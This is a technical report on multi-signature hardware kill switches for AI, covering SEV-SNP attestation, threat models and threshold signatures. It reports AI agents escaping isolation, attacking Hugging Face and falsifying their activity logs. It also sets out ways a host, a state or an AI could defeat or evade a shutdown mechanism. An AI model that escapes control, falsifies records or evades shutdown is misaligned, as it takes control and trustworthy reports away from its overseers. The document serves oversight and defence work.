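# Multi-signature hardware kill switches for AI systems, with AMD SEV-SNP attestation and its threat model

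## What a hardware kill switch is for

A kill switch for an AI system stops the system's computation without relying on the cooperation of the system or the company that operates it. Refineries and chemical plants have comparable safety systems that halt the process when conditions become hazardous, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) takes these as its starting point. A multi-signature hardware kill switch adds two requirements. Several independent people or institutions, each holding a cryptographic key, must agree before the AI may run (or, in some designs, before it must stop). The hardware must then enforce their decision, so that nobody has to trust the operator to carry it out. One candidate for the hardware is SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors that protects a running system from the machine owner's software.

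Someone must be able to carry out a stop. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a stop can act at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre or a range of network addresses, and that the party with technical control at a given level may not be the developer. For a hardware switch, the most important party is the host, whoever owns or physically holds the machines that run the AI. Whether simply cutting the power is enough depends largely on the host.

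### When cutting the power is enough, and when it is not

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until processors calculate with it. A host who wants the AI stopped and knows which machines are running it can shut down those machines and any backup generators, so cryptography adds nothing in that case.

OpenAI has built a less drastic version of this for its own research machines. Its system, Control Room, gives every job an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before answering a request from that job, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it. This can take up to 35 seconds, a delay OpenAI attributes to the temporary storage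 of earlier permissions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. However, OpenAI owns every part of the system, so a regulator who wanted a job stopped would have to ask the company, and there is no outside check on staff who remove the permission step.

Shutting down an AI is much harder for outsiders. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. A data centre operator may refuse or be out of reach, and a court order takes time. Disconnecting the site from the grid may achieve little, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connection. A switch that the data centre operator cannot override is therefore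 most clearly needed when that operator is unwilling to shut the AI down.

A deceived host is a different problem. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The resulting agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own over many steps) breaks into a few hundred organisations while giving the firm falsified logs. The firm would presumably stop the agent if it knew, but monitoring may not detect the attacks in time. In a test that Anthropic reported, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped its automated monitor in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A hardware kill switch does not solve this problem, because outside key holders who read the same falsified logs will go on approving the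 system. Their independence from the firm helps only if they also have information that does not come from those logs.

A hardware kill switch is also meant for cases where nobody can find the host. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no reliable method exists for sending an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The switch therefore has to make the chip halt unless it receives fresh permission at intervals, much as a train's dead man's handle applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

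Most of these measures fail once the weights have been copied, because a developer can shut down its own service while copies keep running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Hardware can partly solve this in two ways. Designers can build locks into all chips capable of running such a model, or developers can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to approved machines, so that a stolen file is useless by itself. Neither method stops an unencrypted copy from running on a machine without a lock.

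### Signatures, quorums, protected machines and attestation

A digital signature protects a permission from forgery when it passes through untrusted hands. The signer holds a private key and a mathematically linked public key. The signature is a short string computed from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that it matches both. If the message is altered, the check fails. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) applies this to a licence, a signed permission to compute that runs out. Its example is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about eleven and a half days at a billion cycles a second. The serial number lets the chip keep a record of used licences. Without that record, the chip would accept an old licence as readily as a new one, because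 a signature shows who approved a message but not whether it has already been used.

A single private key is a single point of failure, because it can be stolen or its holder can be bribed or compelled by a court order. An m-of-n quorum lets any m of the n signers act together, but no fewer. Under a three-of-five rule, a thief with two keys cannot act, and if two signers lose their keys, the other three still can. Blocking a decision takes n − m + 1 refusals, which is three in this case. Petrie suggests that two thirds of a set of approved regulators might have to sign each licence, and notes that the choice is partly political because it depends on who regulates the chips.

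Keys and signatures establish who approved what, but a machine in the host's possession has to check them. Cloud companies normally run customers' programs in virtual machines, complete simulated computers that share one physical computer. The host's hypervisor, the software that creates, schedules and stops these virtual machines, can ordinarily read everything inside them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that access. The processor isolates an area whose contents the machine's other software cannot read or change undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this protection as holding even against the hardware's owner. How far it holds against someone with physical access is a serious question for any kill switch built on a TEE. The TEE's purpose here is to stop the host from running a model without permission. It does not keep a program running,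 because the host can still switch the machine off.

Attestation gives a remote signer reason to believe that a TEE is running and that the right program is inside. As Petrie describes it, the chip collects information about itself and signs it with a private key belonging to that device, while the manufacturer keeps track of the matching public keys. The information can include a cryptographic hash of the software, a short value that changes if the software changes at all. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one and only then hands over a secret such as a decryption key. Attestation identifies the code that started but doesn't show that the code is free of mistakes.

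### The two directions of failure

A kill switch can fail by letting the AI run when it should stop or by stopping it when it should run. People usually have the first failure in mind, but the second matters as soon as hospitals or utilities depend on the system. Attackers or governments that can trigger the switch can also use it to shut down other people's lawful work. Preventing both failures is a security goal of Petrie's 2025 design, in which a thief who obtains the signing keys can issue unlimited licences and an attacker who destroys every copy of the keys permanently disables the chips.

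Remedies for one failure tend to make the other worse. Backup copies of a key protect against loss but give a thief more places to find it. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that a network outage does not halt legitimate users, but these also let a dangerous system run for days after the signers have refused to renew. That is very slow compared with Control Room's 35 seconds. An expiring licence is best seen as a backstop for when the host is hostile or hidden, and a cooperative host would want a fast stop as well.

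The default matters as much as the threshold. If four of five signers must approve every licence to run, two refusals stop the AI, but if four must instead approve an order to stop, two refusals keep it running. Control Room defaults to stopping, and model output ceases if Control Room itself goes down. That seems reasonable for internal research, but it is a harder choice for a model that runs a public service, where Feldgoise and colleagues' warning that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage fully applies.

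### From export controls to off-switches

The idea of licensing AI chips began as a remedy for smuggling. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers on what it called on-chip governance. The report argues that US export controls on chips must be very broad to work, which harms American firms, and that mechanisms on the chips themselves could help. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, reported that a government or an international regulator would issue licences and renew them periodically, and could cut off AI training by refusing to renew one. Some of the groundwork already existed. In a later primer, CNAS (2024) pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that admits only legitimate system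 software.

Petrie adapted the licence from earlier proposals for "offline licensing" by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues. He worked out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in software, and thought this might take a year. The purpose widened in August 2024, when *Interim Report*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor beside each AI chip enforces rules that only a quorum can change. The aim was to let rival states keep an agreement without a trusted third party. The report also warned that requiring chips to accept regular updates could force ever more restrictive rules on their owners, and suggested that a chip might always be able to fall back on a minimal set of rules. In 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still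 treated chip licensing as a future measure, for use if the risks warrant it. Petrie's embedded off-switches, which spread thousands of small locks across each chip, followed in September 2025.

By 2025, the stated motives included loss of control over AI as well as misuse, but the security target was still based on chip smuggling. That year's design is meant to prevent an adversary, such as a secret project with a billion dollars, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. That threshold is sensible for a clandestine training effort, but a copied model could need far fewer chips to run. A lock that an expert can defeat on a few dozen chips at great expense might therefore meet the original goal and still fail against a single escaped system.

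### Why shutdown became a practical question in 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records independently. They counted roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

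The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, although an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. OpenAI could stop the runs and began doing so once it understood that something was wrong. A quorum of outside signers would have had no more reason to refuse a licence in the second week of July than OpenAI had to end the tests, unless the signers had better monitoring.

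So the incident is fairly good evidence that developers may not know when to stop their systems, but poor evidence that they will refuse to. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But a host would consult these same records before deciding to shut a system down. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI reports, based on its own retrospective tests, that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

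IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI also changed its own rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for serious cases. OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9.

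### What exists and what remains a proposal

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. The table combines his ratings with the products and designs described above.

| Part | State in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software stop under the developer's control | In use across OpenAI's research infrastructure | ETV Bharat |
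| TEEs and attestation | Commercial products; proof of AI workloads to a regulator still needs research and development | Ansari |
| Paid licences that unlock chip features | Commercial product (Intel On Demand) | Ansari |
| Off-switch built into an AI chip | Detailed designs; needs research and development | Ansari; Petrie |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' signatures | Speculative; no prototype | Ansari |

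The published literature describes no deployed system that combines a quorum of signers, an attested program and control over a model's keys. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that work had begun on a proof of concept using off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. Ansari lists basic unsettled questions about multi-party approval, including how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signer does not respond.

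He also considers AMD's SEV-SNP less directly relevant to frontier AI than Nvidia's equivalent, because AMD's attestation sits mainly on the central processor while the heavy computation runs on separate AI chips. This objection applies to any plan to measure or police training with SEV-SNP alone. It applies less to a narrower use, in which a protected program on the central processor releases the model's decryption key only if the signers have approved. The AI chip that receives the decrypted weights still needs its own protection.

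## The threat model: who might defeat or misuse the switch

A threat model specifies which attackers a system must withstand, what each can access, and which attacks its designers exclude. A kill switch must withstand both people who want to run an AI without permission and people who want to stop an AI that has permission to run. AMD wrote SEV-SNP's threat model for rented cloud computers, and it differs most from the kill switch's in how it treats the host.

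### The adversaries

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), lists four possible attackers on a TEE: another customer on the same computer, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer (or anyone powerful enough to coerce it). The other customer matters least for a kill switch, because the host can do everything that customer can and more. The threat model for a kill switch must also include corrupt signers, outsiders who want to shut down a lawful system, and the AI itself.

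| Adversary | Access | Aim | What it can already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Full control of the host's software, but not of the hardware | Copy the model or run it without permission | Pause, copy or end virtual machines; change a program before it starts; drop network traffic |
| Host with physical possession | The building, the power supply and the inside of the server | The same | All of the above; attach equipment to a running machine |
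| Thief of chips or weights | Stolen hardware or a copied file, in an unknown place | Use or sell the model or the chips | Run unencrypted weights on any chip without a lock; study stolen chips at leisure |
| State | Specialised laboratories, legal power over companies, perhaps part of the supply chain | Unlock its own chips or disable another country's | Probe or edit individual chips; compel suppliers and signers; plant a backdoor during manufacture |
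| Chip vendor | The keys that vouch for genuine chips; closed firmware | Usually none of its own, but it may act under compulsion | Vouch for a false chip; sign weakened firmware |
| Dishonest minority of signers (fewer than m) | Their own keys | Obstruct decisions | Withhold signatures; block approval if they number n − m + 1 |
| Dishonest majority of signers (m or more) | Enough keys to approve | Permit a dangerous system or stop a lawful one | Issue valid orders that the hardware will accept |
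| Outsider hostile to a lawful system | The network between signers and machines | Stop the system | Interrupt the delivery of permissions; put pressure on signers |
| The AI system | Whatever its operator has granted, plus any stolen credentials | Keep running, or run elsewhere | Execute code; falsify records; act through other people's accounts |

One party can appear in several rows. A government might own the data centre, hold one of the signing keys and have legal power over the chip's manufacturer. The signers would then be less independent than you would expect from their number.

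### Covert projects and nation-states

Petrie designed his embedded off-switches with two levels of attacker in mind. The main one is a secret billion-dollar project run by a non-state group with a lot of hardware expertise. The more ambitious goal is to resist a nation-state that already has the chips and is openly trying to unlock them. Petrie allows that such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

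If the goal is to protect 10,000 or more chips, a project that spent its whole $1 billion budget on unlocking them would have at most $100,000 for each, so a lock that cost more than that to defeat would be good enough. But at $100,000 per chip, unlocking 50 chips would cost only $5 million, which many organisations that want to run a single stolen model could afford.

Ansari sorts attackers by what they can do to hardware in their possession. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties mostly look for flaws in firmware and in the way a chip checks its licence. Well-funded non-state groups can also buy equipment that extracts secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or that makes a security check malfunction by disturbing the chip's voltage. States can edit the circuits of individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. He therefore considers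 a backdoor planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would be present in the whole production run.

He concludes from this that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to defeat. Cheating must leave the first two groups worse off than complying would, and tampering by a state must leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That is a sensible standard for a treaty, where being caught has consequences. It seems too weak for an emergency shutdown, since finding evidence afterwards does not stop a running AI. It also would do little to deter Petrie's second attacker, who is not hiding anything.

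The chip vendor is a particular problem when rival states are involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of relying on features built into AI chips. A government asked to accept such a switch will want to know whether a rival can compel the manufacturer to weaken it. Users also can't inspect the lowest layers of a TEE, so they have to trust the vendor's firmware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) offers some reassurance, since every user of the hardware gets the same firmware and a host therefore can't use it to single out one victim. But this wouldn't deter a state that wanted a backdoor in every chip.

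### Signers, outsiders and the AI itself

Hardware can check that a signature is valid but not that the signer was honest. If approval requires m signatures, m dishonest signers can approve anything, and a smaller group may still be able to block approval. For example, if four of five signers must approve each permission to run, two corrupt signers could shut down a lawful service by withholding their signatures.

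Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, because verification systems that can also enforce are open to abuse. This protects against one official who oversteps, but not against m signers who agree to misuse the switch or a government that can compel m of them. Petrie treats how the authorising parties reach their decisions as out of scope, so his design assumes an honest quorum.

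An outsider who wants to stop a lawful system may not need any keys. If the machines stop by default, the outsider can block the connection that delivers their permissions until the current ones expire. Petrie adds that the locks must not become a way to steal data from a chip or alter its calculations. The outsider could also be a foreign government. Ansari warns that remote disablement would give the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, leverage that importing countries will resist.

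The AI system itself is the most recent addition to these lists of possible attackers. Ma and Forzani point out in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) that existing proposals for controlling AI hardware mainly assume the attacker is a person who should not have the chip. They add the case of an AI agent that an honest user starts but that then pursues a different goal. In their threat model, the agent may execute code, modify the low-level programs it runs on and interact with the operating system. They assume that neither the agent nor a human attacker can alter the chip's circuits.

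That assumption seems fair for an adversary that consists only of software. But an AI doesn't need to attack the chip if it can reach the accounts of the people in charge of it. With an administrator's credentials it has the administrator's powers, and with a stolen signing credential it can act as one dishonest signer. A quorum contains the damage as long as the AI has fewer than m signing credentials. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from an American non-profit research organisation, describes a related risk, that an attacker who takes over a program with a valid credential can keep using that credential until it expires or someone revokes it. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

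### What SEV-SNP protects against

For its earlier technology for encrypting virtual machines, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that was not malicious but might have faults an attacker could exploit. *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (AMD, 2020) drops that assumption for SEV-SNP. It treats the hypervisor as malicious and possibly working with the start-up software, device drivers and other virtual machines on the server.

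*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes what an attacker who controls the hypervisor can do. The attacker can choose which physical memory a virtual machine receives, and can pause, copy, resume or move the machine. The attacker also controls the machine's virtual disks and network connections.

SEV-SNP offers three protections against such a hypervisor. The first is confidentiality. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The second is integrity, which AMD defines as a guarantee that when a virtual machine reads a private page of its memory, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The hypervisor therefore cannot substitute old or false data undetected. The third is attestation, which lets the virtual machine prove to a remote party which code it started with.

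All three depend on trust in AMD. According to Asad and colleagues, users must trust that the company put no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and writes firmware without exploitable faults. Researchers have already extracted the secret behind attestation from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which allowed them to forge reports. Users must also trust the code they run inside the protected virtual machine. A backdoored program still receives a valid attestation report, so the report is useful only to a signer who knows which measurements belong to good software.

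AMD also places several kinds of attack outside the threat model:

- **Availability.** The hypervisor can refuse to run a virtual machine, starve it of resources or end it at any moment.
- **Side channels.** An attacker may infer secrets from timing or from traces in parts of the processor that the virtual machine shares with other software. AMD has added defences against some of these attacks, but it expects programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, in a way that gives little away.
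- **Invasive physical attack.** Memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later. It is not meant to withstand someone who tampers with the connection between processor and memory while the machine is running.

AMD has slightly narrowed its threat model's exclusion of physical attacks. Asad and colleagues report that current firmware checks for one kind of memory manipulation at start-up and that the attestation report shows whether the check finished. Other physical attacks remain excluded. Researchers from three European universities reported one that required access to the motherboard, and AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside the published threat model.

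ANSSI considers confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in TEEs, a worthwhile extra layer of defence. But it judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks, even though it was built to stop that kind of attacker. The agency also notes that none of the main platforms had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation, the usual international security certification. It advises anyone facing a hostile administrator to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. The signers of a kill switch often can't take that advice, because the machines belong to the party they want to restrain.

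### When the host owns the building

In the cloud, a customer rents a machine and wants to keep its data from the company that runs it. The two have a contract, and usually both want the program to run. With a kill switch, the signers may have no contract with the host. The host may also badly want to run the model when the signers have refused permission, in which case the attacker owns the machine.

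That creates a difficulty with physical access, because the company that operates the hypervisor in a cloud data centre normally also owns the servers. As Asad and colleagues describe it, users distrust the company as operator of the hypervisor but trust it, as owner of the hardware, not to attack the chips. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cloud provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. But a covert project has no customers to lose, and a state that regards a model as vital to its security might accept the loss.

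The equipment is not much of an obstacle either, since Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks on a running machine's memory connection that cost less than $1,000. Both Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their threat models. A host that is willing to tamper with a live machine may therefore be able to break a TEE's guarantees alone. Trask and colleagues give the common summary that the host and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to do this, which holds for a host that only looks at the contents of its memory and disks.

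MITRE distinguishes between the cloud and embedded systems, meaning computers built into other equipment. An attacker often has physical possession of an embedded system, whereas in the cloud the provider controls physical access and the customer worries about the provider's software. MITRE therefore leaves physical tampering to the cloud provider's own security. A kill switch aimed at a hostile host belongs with the embedded systems, although it may use a processor designed for the cloud. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes the same point about AI chips in general, that their users become potential attackers once the chips have to enforce rules.

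The designs also differ in how many machines an attacker must defeat. Petrie's design has thousands of locks on each chip, and someone who wants 10,000 chips must repeat the work 10,000 times. When a design instead releases a model's decryption key to an attested machine, a host needs to break into only one approved machine while the key is inside to copy the weights and run them anywhere. Ansari observes that physical attacks do not scale, but that does little to protect this design.

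The cloud model fits much better when the AI's operator is a tenant. For example, a firm might rent machines from a large provider that has no interest in the firm's model, while the signers want to restrain the firm. The provider's physical security then helps the signers, since the firm never touches the hardware. The signers still need to know that the machine is in that provider's building, and ordinary attestation reports do not show where a machine is. Rezabek and colleagues propose linking the processor's report to evidence of location from a second security component, which the provider certifies. They built their prototype on Intel's technology and say that, to support this, SEV-SNP would first need to measure software after launch as well as at launch.

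Even a neutral provider may control more of the protected machine than the signers expect. According to ANSSI, providers often supply the virtual machine's start-up firmware and other components inside the trusted area, and the attestation report may not cover all of these. Some also offer to check attestation reports for customers. MITRE lists compromise or coercion of such a service as a threat, since it could approve a machine that should fail or reject one that should pass. Signers can avoid relying on such a service by verifying the chip's signature themselves, as Trask and colleagues arranged in their system.

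### Withholding a secret instead of sending a stop order

The lack of any availability guarantee can weaken a kill switch, but it also helps a host shut down an AI. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor and can end any virtual machine, whether or not the software inside cooperates. An AI running inside a protected machine therefore cannot use SEV-SNP to resist a host that wants to shut it down. However, memory encryption also prevents the host from seeing what the AI is doing.

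An unwilling host is harder to deal with. When the signers agree to stop a model, they send a signed order to a trustworthy program inside the protected machine, but the order has to pass through network equipment that the host controls, and the host can discard it. SEV-SNP prevents the host from reading the program's memory or forging its contents undetected, but it cannot guarantee that a message arrives. MITRE reaches the same conclusion about messages in the other direction. Nothing can force a compromised machine to send a warning, so whoever is waiting for news must treat a long silence as a sign of failure.

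A host that controls the network can block a stop order, so the switch should instead require a message before the system can run. The developer can encrypt the weights and require enough signers to approve before an attested program receives the key. If the host blocks those messages, it cannot read the weights.

Withholding the key is fully effective only until the key has been released. After that, the key and the decrypted weights are in the machine's memory, and the host can disconnect the machine from the network and keep the model running. The program inside must therefore erase the key on its own when its permission expires. To do so, it needs a reliable way to measure elapsed time, even though the hypervisor can pause and resume the virtual machine at any point. A host that extracts the key during this period keeps permanent access to the model.

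This protection can also interrupt service for legitimate users. A machine waiting for permission will not run the model if the signers refuse, a cable breaks, or an attacker blocks the messages to shut down a lawful service, because it cannot distinguish between these cases.

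## How a quorum of signers authorises an action

A protected machine must check that at least m of the n signers have approved before it runs or stops a model on their authority. The signers can each sign separately, and the machine counts the signatures. They can also split a single key and reassemble it when needed, or sign jointly using shares of a key that is never assembled. All three methods enforce an m-of-n rule, but they differ in where a thief could find a complete key and in how easily the group can replace a member.

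### Counting separate signatures

In the simplest design, each of the n signers has an ordinary key pair, and the machine stores their public keys and the number of signatures required, m. Signers who approve an action sign the same licence or stop order, and the machine acts once it has m valid signatures from different signers. It has to check that the signers differ, because otherwise one person could sign three times and be counted as three signers. There is no master key to steal, and a thief who steals one signer's key can supply only one of the m signatures.

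Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents a working quorum check for small devices. His bootloader, the program that starts a device and loads its other software, rejects a firmware update unless enough of the project's maintainers have signed it. He tested it on an STM32F4, a general-purpose microcontroller with little memory, so counting signatures doesn't need special hardware.

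With this design, signers can approve at different times without communicating with each other, and the signatures show who approved. The same keys can also serve several rules, such as requiring five signatures on a permission to run but only three on an emergency stop. The main drawback is that every machine needs an updated list of public keys whenever a signer changes.

### Splitting one key into shares

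Counting signatures works when a trustworthy program checks them, but it can't by itself keep a secret from everyone until m people agree. That requires dividing the secret, and *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method. The paper opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

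Shamir's method gives each signer a single number, no longer than the secret. It works because two points determine a line, three points a parabola, and m points a curve of degree m − 1. A dealer chooses a random curve whose value at x = 0 is the secret and gives each signer a different point on it. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after division by that prime matters.

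A small example with a 2-of-3 rule uses the prime 17. The secret is 7 and the dealer picks a random slope of 3, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three signers receive these shares:

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, f(3) = 16

Suppose signers 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. Each multiplies their share by a weight that depends only on who is taking part. Signer 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and signer 3's is 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weights are therefore 27, which reduces to 10, and −9, which reduces to 8. The weighted sum is

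10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228 = 13 × 17 + 7,

and the remainder is the secret, 7.

Signer 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. A single share therefore reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. Real systems use much larger primes, often around 2²⁵².

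Plain secret sharing exposes the whole key twice, first on the dealer's machine and again wherever the signers combine their shares. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing device accepts cards from any three executives, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and then destroys it. He argued that the device needs no protection against inspection because it holds no secret between signings. But anyone who tampers with it can copy the key the next time it signs, and can then sign without the executives. Plain secret sharing is therefore reasonable for backups and rare emergencies, but poorly suited to signers who distrust each other and must renew a licence every few days.

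### Signing without assembling the key

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes threshold schemes as distributed computations that do the work of a cryptographic algorithm without assembling the private key in any one place. In a threshold signature scheme, each signer computes a partial result from their share of the key, and the partial results combine into one ordinary signature. The machine that checks the signature needs only one public key and no special software.

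Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a scheme of this kind, also known as RFC 9591. It produces Schnorr signatures, which are unusually easy to divide among several people. A single signer with private key s picks a fresh secret number r, called a nonce, and publishes a commitment to it, a value that fixes r without revealing it. Hashing the commitment, the public key and the message gives a number c, the challenge. The signer then computes

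z = r + c × s,

and the signature consists of the commitment and z.

Since s is a weighted sum of the shares, each signer can compute their own part of z. Take the shares from the example above and a challenge of 5, and suppose that signer 1 picks the nonce 4 and signer 3 picks 9. Modulo 17, their partial results are:

- **Signer 1:** 4 + 5 × 10 × 10 = 504, which reduces to 11
- **Signer 3:** 9 + 5 × 8 × 16 = 649, which reduces to 3

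The total is 14. Someone who held the whole key, 7, and used the combined nonce, 13, would get the same answer, because 13 + 5 × 7 = 48, which also reduces to 14. Neither signer has learned the whole key.

In the first round of FROST, each signer picks two nonces and publishes commitments to both. In the second, each signer receives the message and everyone's commitments, and multiplies one of their own nonces by a factor computed from all of these. This ties the signer's partial signature to one message and one group of signers, which blocks forgeries that worked against earlier Schnorr threshold schemes. *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) proves the original protocol secure as long as the attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold and cannot solve the discrete logarithm problem, on which the security of Schnorr signatures depends.

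Signers must never use a nonce twice. If signer 1 reused the nonce 4 with a challenge of 6, the partial result would be 9, and anyone who had seen both results could subtract one from the other to work out signer 1's share. Connolly and colleagues therefore require signers to delete each nonce after use. A signer who restores a computer from a backup between the two rounds could accidentally break this rule.

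#### Creating the shares

The protocol does not assemble the key during signing, but the signers need shares of it before they can sign. Connolly and colleagues describe a trusted dealer who generates the key, distributes the shares and then deletes everything. The whole key therefore exists on the dealer's machine during setup, and the signers have to trust that the dealer deleted it.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each signer secretly picks a random line, sends every other signer one point on it, and then adds up the points they hold. Suppose the three signers choose 2 + x, 4 + 5x and 1 + 14x. Signer 1 holds the points 3, 9 and 15, which add up to 27, or 10 modulo 17. The three lines add up to 7 + 20x, or 7 + 3x modulo 17, so the signers get the same shares as before (10, 13 and 16), but none of them ever knows the 7. Full protocols also let signers check that the others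 sent consistent points. RFC 9591 leaves the choice of such a protocol to the implementer.

#### Threshold ECDSA

Many devices, including Tolkachev's bootloader, check ECDSA signatures, a different format that is harder to produce jointly. The formula requires dividing by the nonce. *Improving security for users of decentralized exchanges through multiparty computation* (2021) explains that no single signer may know the nonce, because anyone who does can compute the private key from the finished signature. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) points out that the signers must therefore hold both the nonce and the key in shares. They can add hidden numbers by each adding their own shares, but dividing by one takes a longer exchange of messages.

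Researchers have since made threshold ECDSA practical. In earlier protocols, any participant could make a signing attempt fail without the others knowing who was responsible. Gennaro and Goldfeder (2020) addressed this problem in *One Round Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Abort*. A designer who can choose the signature format would still do better with Schnorr signatures, because the protocol is simpler and leaves less room for mistakes.

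#### Stalled signatures and careless signers

Threshold signing needs more cooperation than counting separate signatures. In FROST, a coordinator chooses which signers will take part, passes messages between them and adds up the results. Every chosen signer must finish the protocol honestly, so any one of them can spoil an attempt by sending a false result or not replying. The coordinator can identify who sent a false result and try again with someone else. Under a 7-of-9 rule, two uncooperative signers can therefore delay a signature but not prevent it.

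The coordinator holds no secrets and can't forge anything, but it can block a signature by refusing to do its job. Giving the role to the host, or to anyone else who gains from a failed signature, would be a mistake. Connolly and colleagues note that signers can do without a coordinator by sending their messages directly to one another.

They also recommend that signers check each message before signing, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". If a signer's server automatically approves every licence request, a thief has one more key to steal, but that signer isn't judging whether the AI should run. A finished threshold signature doesn't show who took part, so the signers would have to keep a separate record to make it easier to establish responsibility afterwards.

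| Construction | Where the whole key exists | What the machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | No shared key; each signer holds a complete key of their own | m signatures against a list of n public keys |
| Shamir secret sharing | On the dealer's machine, and again wherever signers combine shares | One ordinary signature, if the shared secret is a signing key |
| Threshold signature with a dealer | On the dealer's machine, once | One ordinary signature |
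| Threshold signature with distributed key generation | Nowhere | One ordinary signature |

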